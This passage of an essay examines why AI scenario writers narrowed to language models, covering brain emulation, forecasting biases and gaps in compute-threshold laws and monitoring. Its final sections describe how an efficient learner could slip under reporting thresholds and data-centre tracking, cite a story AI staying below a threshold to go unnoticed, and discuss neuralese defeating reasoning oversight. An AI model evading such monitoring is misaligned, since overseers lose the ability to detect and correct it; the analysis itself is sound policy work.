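Little of this evidence counts against emulation itself. The fly maps came out, the cost per neuron fell, and nobody found a reason why copying a brain should be impossible. The worm results suggest that emulation will need more biological detail than the optimists hoped, which is a reason to expect it later. Somebody who believed the roadmap in 2008 could still expect emulation "before mid-century", though with less confidence.

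Language models did much more to push emulation out of the scenarios, because they improved so much faster. The price of mapping a neuron halves about every five years, while by Epoch AI's figures the effective compute behind language models grew more than tenfold each year. These rates measure different things, but emulation would probably lag on any comparison. AI companies also have far more people and money. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields.

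Emulation also requires many intermediate steps, and nobody has finished any of them. Researchers would first need a validated emulation of a worm or fly, then of a mouse, and a human brain has over a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves listed AI among the technologies that might overtake emulation. A forecaster in 2026 is right to give emulation only a very small chance, perhaps a percent or two, of producing the first advanced AI.

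Money may well explain the difference, and emulation might have moved faster with a hundredth of the spending on AI. But a forecaster has to predict what people will fund, and investors can already sell the output of an unfinished language model, while a partial emulation of a mouse brain has no customers.

### Second rather than first

Emulation could still change the world if it came after advanced AI, and advanced AI would probably bring it sooner. Software that traces neurons has already removed much of the human labour from connectomics, and AI systems that can do research could help with the translation step, which is mainly a problem of inferring function from images. The September videos include a small example. According to *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, a graduate student at Georgia Tech used GPT-6 Astra to put the male fly's connectome into the game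 Minecraft within two days of its publication.

But the student used a map that had taken 44 person-years to make, and AI sped up only the programming. Somebody still has to slice the tissue, run the microscopes and record from live animals. Advanced AI might design better instruments, but it could not skip the experiments, so emulation might come a year or several decades after the first advanced AI.

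*The Age of Em* would need rewriting if language models came before emulations. Hanson's economy depends on ems being the cheapest workers, and if language models already do most jobs for less, firms have little reason to rent a copied person. Demand for ems would have to come from elsewhere. Sandberg and Bostrom mention people who want a backup copy of themselves, and Eth's safety researchers might want a team of fast, trustworthy emulated humans to check what the machines are doing.

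Emulations would also raise questions that language models mostly do not. An emulation would be a copy of a real person who had a family, property and a vote. Somebody would have to decide whether the copy inherits any of these, whether a person can consent on behalf of copies who do not exist yet, and whether an employer may delete one. Because the copy would remember being human, courts could not put off these questions by doubting that it has a mind, as they can with a chatbot.

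Mineault reports that some people were already uneasy about the virtual flies, and one worried that they were being tortured. He thinks these simulations aren't conscious, and given how they work he is very probably right, but it will be harder to be sure about a simulated mouse.

Few people now work on the ethics and social consequences of whole brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say they leave these subjects out, as the 2007 workshop did, and people who write about AI and society mostly don't discuss emulation.

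### Being first and deserving a scenario

The case for dropping emulation therefore concerns only which route will come first. By the RAND team's standard, an unlikely route can still deserve a scenario. Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2008 that even an unlikely event is worth studying if its effects would be large enough.

To use invented numbers, a planner might give emulation a 2% chance of producing the first advanced AI, and a 30% chance of arriving within 20 years after another route succeeds. A writer who considers only the first number will leave emulation out, despite its 30% chance of arriving later. This is easy to do because most scenarios stop soon after advanced AI arrives.

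Not every set of scenarios needs to include emulation. A scenario that ends in 2030 can leave it out, since nobody will have emulated a person by then. A planner with only four scenarios to write might reasonably prefer one in which language models stall, or one built on Byrnes's brain-like AGI, which could arrive much sooner and with less warning. Emulation would give decades of notice, so a government could watch for a validated emulation of a mouse brain and do most of its planning after that.

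In a set of scenarios that runs to 2050 or later, emulation probably fits best in a future that starts with another kind of AI. A ministry could take a scenario in which language models succeed in the 2030s and add a working human emulation ten years later. It would then have to decide who counts as a citizen, a question that would not come up if it varied only the speed of takeoff or the number of companies.

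## Evidence, herding and availability as explanations

Writers dropped emulation and five other routes from their scenarios, although nobody had shown that any of them could not work. The six cases otherwise differ considerably.

| Case | Routes covered | Main reason for the choice | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Five paths, including AI and emulation | One path may succeed if another fails | Open-ended |
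| Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) | Large neural networks of any sort | GPT-3's results | No dates |
| Cotra's Bio Anchors (2020) | One very large trained network | Forecasters can estimate its cost | To 2100 |
| Six narrative scenarios (2021–2026) | Language models in five, evolved networks in one | Existing systems with published trends | Mostly under ten years |
| Works that kept other routes (2021–2026) | Seven paths in MTAIR, brain-like AGI in Byrnes, a brief mention in GO-Science | Disagreement among experts, or the example of the brain | From 2030 to about 2050 |
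| Whole brain emulation (2008–2025) | Copying one person's brain | Engineers can list the steps | Mid-century or later |

The works that consider the most routes to advanced AI either give no dates or cover decades, while most of those that consider only language models cover ten years or less. Cotra's Bio Anchors is an exception, because it considers one kind of machine but extends to 2100.

Four explanations for the narrowing are worth testing, and each would leave different traces:

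- If writers simply followed the evidence, the attention they give to other routes should roughly match the doubt that remains.
- If they were herding, which means moving towards other people's judgments for reasons other than the evidence, most views should trace back to a few people. Communities that see the same evidence should also reach different conclusions.
- If the cause is availability, the habit of judging something likely because examples come easily to mind, writers should leave out other routes without having rejected them. They should take those routes seriously when somebody brings them up.
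- If the cause is selection by date, scenarios of the next few years should contain little but language models, because no other route could be ready in time. Scenarios of later decades should contain more.

All four could be true at once.

### How much the evidence justifies

Suppose a forecaster in early 2020 gave scaled neural networks a 30% chance of producing the first advanced AI. That seems a fair starting point, since about 40% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had chosen neural networks, and they could choose as many approaches as they liked. She then sees results that are ten times likelier if scaling works than if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, she multiplies her odds by ten:

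30 : 70 × 10 = 300 : 70, and 300 / 370 ≈ 81%.

That leaves 19% for everything else. Of the 17 scenarios (the six narrative stories, the ten in GO-Science's two sets and Byrnes's), only Byrnes's starts from something other than scaled networks. Gwern's story counts as a scaled-network scenario because its evolved system is still a very large neural network. If each scenario had independently had a 19% chance of taking another route, about three would be expected to do so, and one or none would do so about one time in seven. The count alone is therefore weak evidence that writers neglected the other routes.

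But writers don't pick routes at random. Someone who writes a single story will usually choose the most likely route, so a hundred such writers could all choose language models while each gave other routes a 19% chance. Justified updating therefore explains the single stories fairly well. It explains the sets less well, because a set is meant to cover several plausible futures. GO-Science's 2026 set includes a conflict that disrupts the supply of chips, which is not the most likely future. The team was willing to include a less likely event, but not a different route.

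The figure of ten also hides a problem, because people who doubt scaling don't all expect the same thing. Some expected language models to stop improving soon after GPT-3. Others, including Byrnes, expect them to become very useful and then fall short of advanced AI. The progress since 2020 is strong evidence against the early stall, but somebody who predicted a late one would have expected to see much of it. With invented numbers:

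| Hypothesis | Probability in 2020 | Chance of the progress seen since | Probability now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling reaches advanced AI | 30% | 50% | 64% |
| Scaling stalls early | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Scaling goes far, then falls short | 20% | 40% | 34% |

The forecaster has again raised her probability for scaling by a lot, but she now gives the alternatives 36%, almost all of it to a late stall. To raise scaling much further, she would need to see results that are unlikely if a late stall is coming, such as Byrnes's example of an AI that founds and runs a large company without help.

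The evidence for narrowing to deep learning is also stronger than the evidence for then narrowing to language models. Astral Codex Ten argues that AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is a neural network and already has general intelligence. It adds that AGI will probably use deep learning, which is a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. Neither argument involves text. LeCun accepts deep learning and objects only to language models, while the psychologist Gary Marcus expects the first AGI to combine deep learning with other methods. If our forecaster assigned nine-tenths of her 81% to text pretraining, she would have 73% for language models.

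### Who copied whom

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described how sensible people can end up herding, or copying one another.

Suppose people guess in turn whether scaling will work. Each has a private hint that is right two times out of three, and hears the earlier guesses but not the hints behind them. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows their own hint. If the first two people both say yes, the third should say yes even if her own hint points to no, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth person knows she would say yes either way, so he learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position. Everyone after him says yes for the same reason.

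A hundred people might then agree, but their agreement reflects only the first two hints. Those hints give odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, that the answer is right, so under these rules the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five, however many people join. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt paid students to play a similar game with coloured balls drawn from hidden urns. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where they could, and some led to the wrong answer.

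AI forecasting has some of the same features, since people often hear a date without the reasons for it. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is popular with people who work on AI risk, suggested that everyone might be treating everyone else's view as independent when all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". One commenter recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told them some AI milestone was close, and that when asked why, they said smart people they trusted thought so. The commenter asked a couple of those trusted people and traced the claim to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later. A cascade can be correct, but the dozen people's agreement had added almost no evidence to his own view.

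Another commenter pointed out that hearing the reasons for a forecast doesn't always help. Someone who hears technical reasons for an AI timeline may think they are weighing those reasons when they mostly trust the speaker. The reasons they hear are also selected, because people tend to repeat arguments that favour their own view.

In October 2022, 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong answered a survey accompanying the post about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. They most often named their own independent view and Ajeya Cotra, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next, each with at least twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Giving three points to a first choice, two to a second and one to a third barely changed the results.

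The organisers also grouped people with closely related views, putting Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report together under Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also funded much of the field, so people had a practical reason to know its forecast, whether or not they agreed with it.

This is decent evidence that many people's dates came from a few sources, but it has several weaknesses:

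- Anyone could answer, so the 91 may not represent even the two sites' users.
- The organisers asked only for names, so somebody who gave Cotra's view a little weight looks the same as somebody who adopted it whole.
- "My own view" is an attractive answer. One respondent later suspected that they had given it when what they had was confusion, intuition and beliefs absorbed from the people around them.
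- The survey took place a month before ChatGPT's release, and people may trust different forecasters now.

The largest weakness here is that the organisers asked when advanced AI would arrive but not how it would be built. But a forecast date can depend on an assumption about the design. Cotra got hers by estimating when a developer could afford to train one enormous network, so anyone who took "2050" from her also adopted that assumption about the machine, probably without noticing. Someone who deferred to Yudkowsky would not have adopted it, because he rejected her method.

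Other evidence suggests that forecasters think for themselves. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. They also describe a forecasting tournament on existential risk in which domain experts and skilled general forecasters still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion. Strong herding should have brought them closer together. But these disagreements are about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, and people can disagree about both while sharing an official future in which AGI is a language model.

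Sarma and colleagues may themselves count some evidence twice. They report that surveys, prediction platforms and compute-based models have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus, for example, fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. But the people who use these methods read one another's work. The RAND report thanks Cotra and Kokotajlo, two of the best-known forecasters, for their comments, along with Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of fast AI progress. Some of the agreement must come from everyone watching the same models improve, which is good evidence, but some must come from people moving towards each other's views, which isn't. The overall agreement doesn't show how much comes from each.

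A reader of Scott Alexander's 2026 review of Bio Anchors suggested that social pressure had directly affected Cotra's report by making a date around 2050 feel respectable. He noted that she later moved in the same direction as general opinion, and that she attributed her 2022 changes mostly to thinking and talking with people rather than to events. Alexander replied that she had only one study of algorithmic progress to work with, so she had little room to adjust that number. The reader answered that her 2022 update changed about five other things, any of which could have produced an earlier date in 2020. Neither can prove the point, but if the reader is right, the pressure was towards later dates, which would have left more time for other routes to advanced AI.

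Herding may also partly explain the variety before 2020. Bostrom worked on the 2014 list of paths, the emulation roadmap and the expert survey, and Eth worked on the 2017 paper and MTAIR's map. A reader of all five might have thought that a whole field was considering many routes, when two people had done much of the writing. So herding probably explains part of both periods, and the shift between them may be partly due to readers switching from one small group of writers to another.

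### Routes that come easily to mind

Availability can shape a person's views without any contact with other people's opinions. In *Availability: A Heuristic for Judging Frequency and Probability* (1973), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether K is more often the first or third letter of an English word. Most people said the first, and they typically estimated that K was twice as common there. K is more common in third place, but words that begin with it are much easier to think of.

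In another experiment, people heard lists of 39 names. A list might have 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, or the reverse. Of 99 people asked whether a list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the more famous names. Those names were easier to remember, so there seemed to be more of them.

In 1998, Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer ran studies similar to the letter study and found that availability did not explain people's guesses. The study of famous names seems to be better evidence of the effect, and is closer to the case of AI.

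Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people were more inclined to expect the victory they had imagined, even though they had received no new information about the candidates.

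Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, found that imagining an event can make it seem less likely if it is hard to picture. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus and had some of them imagine having its symptoms. Students who imagined symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch the illness than students who had only read about it. Students who imagined vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it.

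A scenario writer has probably used a language model recently and can easily picture a better one. A brain-like learner is harder to imagine because it would need an algorithm that nobody has discovered. *AI 2027* may therefore lead readers to expect language models to succeed because the scenario is vivid, whatever the strength of its arguments. Its prizes for alternative scenarios were a sensible remedy, provided that some entries described other kinds of AI.

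The best direct evidence for availability comes from the reader of Byrnes's essay who "just stopped thinking about" other kinds of AGI. Another reader said the essay had made them re-evaluate some of the strategic landscape. Byrnes had not argued in it that language models would fail. He mostly reminded people of the human brain, which they presumably already knew about. One would expect availability, but not updating on evidence, to produce a change of mind after a reminder with few new facts.

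These are two comments on one essay, so they show that this happens but not how often. Availability could also explain Byrnes's remark that people readily accept that new methods are possible, then answer every other question as if there will be none. But the remark also fits a person who gives new methods a 10% chance and reasonably leaves them out of most answers. Asking people for a probability could distinguish the two cases. Someone who says 10% has thought about it, while someone who says 40% and still never mentions other routes has probably forgotten them.

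### Stories that end before 2030

Selection by date could explain the narrowing without any bias. In 2026 Kokotajlo forecast a 28% chance that AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. He gave 35% to the next term, 13% to the one after, and 24% to later years. Suppose language models are certain to be the first route if advanced AI arrives in this term, and become less certain the longer it takes. The shares in the third column below are invented.

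| Period | Kokotajlo's probability | Share that goes to language models | Chance of another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2029 | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| 2029–2033 | 35% | 90% | 3.5% |
| 2033–2037 | 13% | 75% | 3.3% |
| Later | 24% | 50% | 12% |

The last column adds up to about 19%, the same as in the simple Bayes example. Somebody with these views could honestly write a scenario set in 2028 that includes only language models. Nearly two-thirds of the probability for other routes falls after January 2037, by which time almost all the narrative scenarios have ended.

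Several cases fit this explanation. GO-Science kept new architectures for its outlook towards 2040, Byrnes's route may be decades away, and Gwern's evolved system appears in an undated story.

A short forecast horizon does not explain the narrowing in Bio Anchors. Cotra's forecast covered 80 years, long enough for several of Bostrom's paths to superintelligence, but included only one kind of machine. The probability distributions behind *AI 2027* also extend for decades, yet Kokotajlo and colleagues treat a new paradigm only as a change in the speed of progress. In both cases the writers needed a quantity they could extrapolate, and effective compute was available.

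Writers' choice of dates also needs explaining. One defence of early dates is that planners should focus on the case that leaves the least time to prepare, and that work done for an early date usually remains useful if AI comes later. The year in *AI 2027* was simply Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. His median moved to 2028 before they finished, and his co-author Eli Lifland explained that changing a nearly complete draft would have been a lot of work. Lifland's own median was later still, but he thought 2027 plausible enough to go ahead.

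Selection by date probably explains more of the pattern in the narrative scenarios than herding or availability does, but it explains very little about the long-range forecasts.

### Researchers who doubt scaling

As of early 2025, many researchers outside the scenario-writing community did not think language models were the likely route to advanced AI, which suggests that the evidence had not settled the matter.

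The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel on the future of AI research under its president, Francesca Rossi. Its 24 researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Their report draws on a survey of 475 AI researchers (Smith 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely. The Decoder adds that more than 60% thought human-like reasoning would need a hybrid system that was at least half symbolic.

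The 76% is weaker evidence than it appears, because respondents chose which chapters' questions to answer. Only 31% answered those on embodied AI, meaning systems that learn through a body in a real environment, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents between 110 and 130 people. The sample was also mostly academic (67%, compared with 19% corporate, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*), and 53% of respondents were in North America.

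The question's wording matters even more, because a researcher who expects language models to succeed after a few more inventions could honestly answer that scaling up current approaches is unlikely to be enough. Kokotajlo and colleagues might almost have given that answer, since the AI in their story changes its method of reasoning and later rewrites part of itself. Respondents were asked about something close to Gwern's strong scaling hypothesis, not whether the first advanced AI will have learned from text. The 76% is therefore good evidence that researchers doubt scale alone will be enough, but much weaker evidence that they expect another route.

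The chapter on embodied AI has more direct evidence. Of the 31% who answered, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research, 80% thought it helpful to learn from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy, and 35% thought artificial evolution a promising way to build such systems. AAAI (2025) notes that these respondents selected themselves, and people who care about robots were presumably more likely to answer. Even so, about 110 people agreed about embodiment, which is roughly 23% of the whole sample and close to the share left over in the Bayes example. Their answers show what they think researchers should study, which may differ from what they expect to succeed first.

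The AI safety community and university researchers have seen much the same published results but appear to disagree about scaling. Herding would produce this kind of disagreement, but we can't tell from the disagreement which group is herding. People in the AI safety community share websites, funders and a few trusted forecasters. University researchers, as AAAI notes, mostly can't afford to build the leading models, so a future in which only enormous models matter would leave many of them with little to do. Some have also been badly surprised before. The same report says that five years earlier most AI researchers would have laughed at the idea of steering a leading AI system by giving it principles written in plain English, as companies now do.

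A commenter on the 2022 deference post described another way groups' views can diverge. When a critic such as Marcus argues that deep learning cannot support AGI, people who have stopped taking him seriously may respond by expecting AGI sooner than they otherwise would. The commenter thought AI safety researchers also overlook whole fields that are relevant, including mainstream cognitive science and the history of technology. Sarma and colleagues agree that forecasting draws on a narrow set of methods and disciplines, and recommend recruiting cognitive scientists and historians of technology, among others.

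For *Deep Limitations? Examining Expert Disagreement over Deep Learning* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about whether deep learning could lead to human-level AI. She collected 40 supposed limitations and traced the disagreement to five open scientific questions about abstraction, generalisation, models that explain causes, whether planning would emerge, and learning by intervening in the world. Some experts thought networks would acquire these abilities as they grew, while others thought people would have to design them in.

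Interviews with 25 people can't show how common each view is, but they show that the doubters had specific reasons. That counts against the idea that the whole research community had simply drifted towards one answer. Cremer's questions also make it possible to check who was right. METR's measurements show that planning has improved a great deal since 2021. This favours the people who expected it to emerge, though developers added reinforcement learning to get there. Learning by intervening remains more doubtful. AAAI argues that a system which only reads text or watches video cannot learn how to act for itself, because it never sees the effects of its own actions. Agents that run code and see it fail now get some of that experience, but only inside a computer.

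Progress since the AAAI survey has probably changed some minds. The Decoder lists weak long-term planning, no continuous learning and no structured memory of past events among the shortcomings the panel described. By late 2026 the evidence on planning was considerably better. Continuous learning after release still seems to be missing from ordinary products.

Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the scaling question since. Other recent surveys ask about dates, effects or particular achievements. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. One quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a $1 million reward, by 2040, and another quarter gave it only 30%. The answers don't indicate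 what kind of AI the experts had in mind. Sarma and colleagues attribute some, but not all, of the disagreement over timelines to different definitions of AGI.

These surveys only partly support the view that the narrowing was a justified response to evidence. They support giving language models much more attention than they had in 2014, but offer little support for ignoring the other routes.

### Money for other approaches

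Investors can lose money by being wrong, so their choices are a useful check on what people say. Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is trying to build systems that learn a model of the world from video and other sensor data. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns from its own experience without depending on human text. Each company reportedly raised about $1 billion in the spring of 2026. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, co-founded Ndea, which takes a hybrid approach that combines deep learning with programs that search for other programs.

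These are large sums for new companies with no products, so the investors had not forgotten the other routes to advanced AI. But they are tiny beside the roughly $410 billion that the four largest American technology companies invested in 2025, of which $2 billion is about 0.5%.

That comparison can't give a probability. Much of the $410 billion went on ordinary cloud computing. Language models also already have customers, so investors have reasons to fund them even if another approach reaches advanced AI first. A laboratory still looking for the right algorithm needs far less money than one training and serving a model for hundreds of millions of people. If Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI needs little compute, that route could succeed on a budget that would barely affect the totals. A lack of money is a good reason to expect slow progress from other approaches, but a weaker one when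 they still need a new idea.

The timing of LeCun's and Silver's fundraising is at least as informative as the amounts. Most of the narrative scenarios came out before it, so their writers had no well-funded rival to language models to describe, whereas a writer in late 2026 has two. If new scenarios begin to include these companies, the earlier focus on language models will look more like a reasonable response to what existed at the time. If new scenarios still leave them out, herding and availability will look like better explanations. Including them would reverse only the second narrowing, to language models, and not the first, because both companies work on scaled deep learning or something near it.

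### The people who don't write scenarios

Who writes scenarios may explain part of the pattern. AAAI describes how the AI research community became cautious about speculating after several "winters", when its promises failed and funding dried up. Before deep learning succeeded, many machine learning researchers even avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence". Others, such as Bostrom, took over thinking about the distant future. The community's caution has weakened since language models improved, but the researchers most doubtful about scaling are still mostly academics, who have little professional reason to write stories with dates for the arrival of AGI.

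People who expect advanced AI soon have a strong reason to write scenarios, because they want others to prepare. Most of them expect it to come from language models, so published scenarios would lean towards language models even if opinion were evenly divided between routes. This resembles selection by date, except that it affects who writes scenarios.

Byrnes has his own reasons for saying less. In a reply to *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?*, he explained that he isn't very enthusiastic about arguing the point. Convincing someone who only wants to build superintelligence as fast as possible would steer them towards the method he thinks works. Convincing someone who is preparing for dangerous language models would draw them away from a group he considers far too small already, and he isn't confident enough in his own view to want that. He has also written that he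 hopes nobody discovers how the cortex learns until there is a much better plan for making AI of that kind safe.

That is a responsible attitude, but it gives the person with the most developed scenario for another route good reasons to leave out the details that would make it easy to imagine. Readers who judge likelihood by how easily they can imagine something, as the students in the illness experiment did, will probably rate his route as less likely than he does.

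## What a single-route scenario set costs in preparedness

Governments have built laws and monitoring around language models, the kind of AI that most scenarios describe. If a different kind of advanced AI came first, some of these measures would still work and others would miss it. Those meant to give early warning would work least well.

### Laws that count FLOP

Lawmakers mostly use training compute to decide which AI models need close supervision. Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer of such a model has to notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

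California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* uses the same threshold, because New York rewrote its law to match California's. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish some basic facts about it and report serious incidents. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan, and the fines in both laws apply only to them.

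These thresholds suit language models fairly well, because more computation has generally meant a more capable model and a developer can work out the amount before training starts. But the Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports.

A machine that learned as efficiently as a person could be trained with less computation than the EU and American thresholds. The unadjusted lifetime anchor in Bio Anchors is 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 10⁹ seconds), which is ten times below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ and a hundred times below the American threshold of 10²⁶. A thousand H100 chips could do that much computation in about 12 days.

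The Commission also has a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, images from text, or video from text.

| System | Training FLOP | EU general-purpose test (10²³) | EU systemic-risk presumption (10²⁵) | California and New York (10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² or less | Below | Below | Below |
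| GPT-3 | 3 × 10²³ | Above | Below | Below |
| Learner at the human lifetime figure | 10²⁴ | Above | Below | Below |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Above | Above | Below |
| Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor | 10²⁸ | Above | Above | Above |

If the lifetime learner could speak or write and its developer sold it in Europe, the developer would have to document it and publish a summary of its training data. The developer would not automatically have to report incidents or assess systemic risks.

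The last row shows how much depends on efficiency. Cotra raised the lifetime figure ten-thousandfold, and a machine that needed that much computation would be far above every threshold. A learner would escape the EU's presumption only if it came within a factor of ten of human efficiency, while the American laws would miss one within a factor of a hundred. Even Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, which needs about 4,000 times as much computation as a brain, would be well above both. Training-compute thresholds are therefore a weak safeguard against a very efficient learner, but a reasonable one against most machines that learn by brute force.

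Emulation is a stranger case, because engineers might do no training at all. Both state laws require a frontier model to be "trained on a broad data set", so a court might have to decide whether the emulated person's early experiences count as one. A robot that learned in simulated worlds might meet the computation threshold in the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model but fail the test because it produces movements instead of language or pictures. The Commission can still treat it as a general-purpose model if it can do a wide range of tasks.

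### Powers to catch what the number misses

The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This covers the lifetime learner well if the Commission knows about it. But a developer below 10²⁵ FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission, so an obscure laboratory could finish its work before the Commission learned of it.

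The Commission must also change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it out of date, which will be necessary even if language models succeed. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms have recently been improving about threefold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Regulators can anticipate this gradual change, but a new method might cut the compute requirement a hundredfold at once.

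California's legislators left less room to adapt their law. They removed models below the compute threshold from the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. They also dropped the attorney general's proposed power to adjust which developers the law covers, replacing it with yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology. They did foresee the problem, because the final act includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose "significant catastrophic risk" and need further legislation.

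New York's law also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. The exemption is sensible if advanced AI costs billions of dollars to train, since no university could afford it. It looks riskier if advanced AI still needs a theory of how the cortex learns, since a university is a fairly likely place to discover one.

American lawmakers may soon rely even more heavily on the 10²⁶ threshold. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports. The threshold appears in both a failed Utah bill and the federal FRONTIER Act, now before Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The federal bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If it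 passed in that form, a state probably could not extend such duties to a system that learns with little compute. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has since proposed letting more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Watching the data centres

A government that wants to know who is building advanced AI can look for very large data centres, which need land, power and chips. In *AI 2027*, officials consider a treaty that depends on being able to see these data centres. The same search would work for a game-playing learner that needs billions of simulated hours. It would also work for brain emulation if that turns out to need the roadmap's middle level of detail, at about ten million chips per emulated person.

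The lifetime learner would go unnoticed, because its thousand chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre among those of other customers. The dangerous AI in Gwern's 2022 story also goes unnoticed, by staying below a reporting threshold of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The real thresholds in Europe and America are higher.

Tracking could still help later. If running one copy of the lifetime learner takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about one H100, a million copies would need about a million chips. A company could hardly replace a large workforce without using buildings that inspectors already knew about. But it could rent those buildings from companies that had been running language models in them, and the buildings would look the same from outside.

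### Tests for agents that read

Evaluators mostly test AI agents by giving them written instructions and a computer, as in METR's tasks, OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. An early brain-like learner might score zero on all of these because it could not yet read. If Byrnes is right that such a system would learn language only near the end of its development, its scores might stay at zero until then, and officials could easily mistake them for evidence of safety.

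Some tests would transfer better to systems that aren't language models. The original ARC puzzles consist of coloured grids, so a system can attempt them without knowing any language. A test of whether an agent can break into a simulated company network measures an outcome, and any system that can operate a computer could take it. Tests with written instructions would also work if developers attached early versions of a new learner to a language model, as Byrnes's most detailed critic expected, because the combined system could read them.

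An emulation would pass or fail a test as the person it was copied from would. Evaluators would learn more by checking whether the copy had that person's memories and habits, which no AI test now does.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Language models write out much of their reasoning before they answer. Overseers can read it, or have another model read it, and look for signs of deception, as researchers do in the happier ending of *AI 2027*.

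A learner that started from scratch would have no reason to think in English. Its internal states might be as hard to interpret as recordings from an animal's brain, and its overseers would need other methods from the start. They might also have trouble training it to behave well, because a system needs to understand language before it can follow written principles.

Hybrids are a partial exception, because people can inspect explicit rules more easily than the numbers inside a network. A hybrid that planned with rules might be easier to oversee than today's models.

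The language-model route could also lose the safeguard of written reasoning, since developers may adopt the wordless reasoning that *AI 2027* calls neuralese. Planning for one route is therefore only part of the reason planners might be unprepared for that loss. Planners who consider only language models could still ask what would happen if the written reasoning disappeared, and several scenario writers already do.

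### What would carry over

Much of the rest would still apply if advanced AI arrived by another route. Both state laws ask large developers to describe how they protect a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from theft. Locks, access controls and staff vetting work equally well for a language model, a game-playing agent or an emulation, whose theft would also be close to kidnapping.

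If a learner were very simple and cheap to train, its developers would need to protect the method as well as the weights. If the method fit in a short guide, as one of Byrnes's commenters thought the core of a language model would, an employee could memorise it, leave, and train a copy without stealing the weights.

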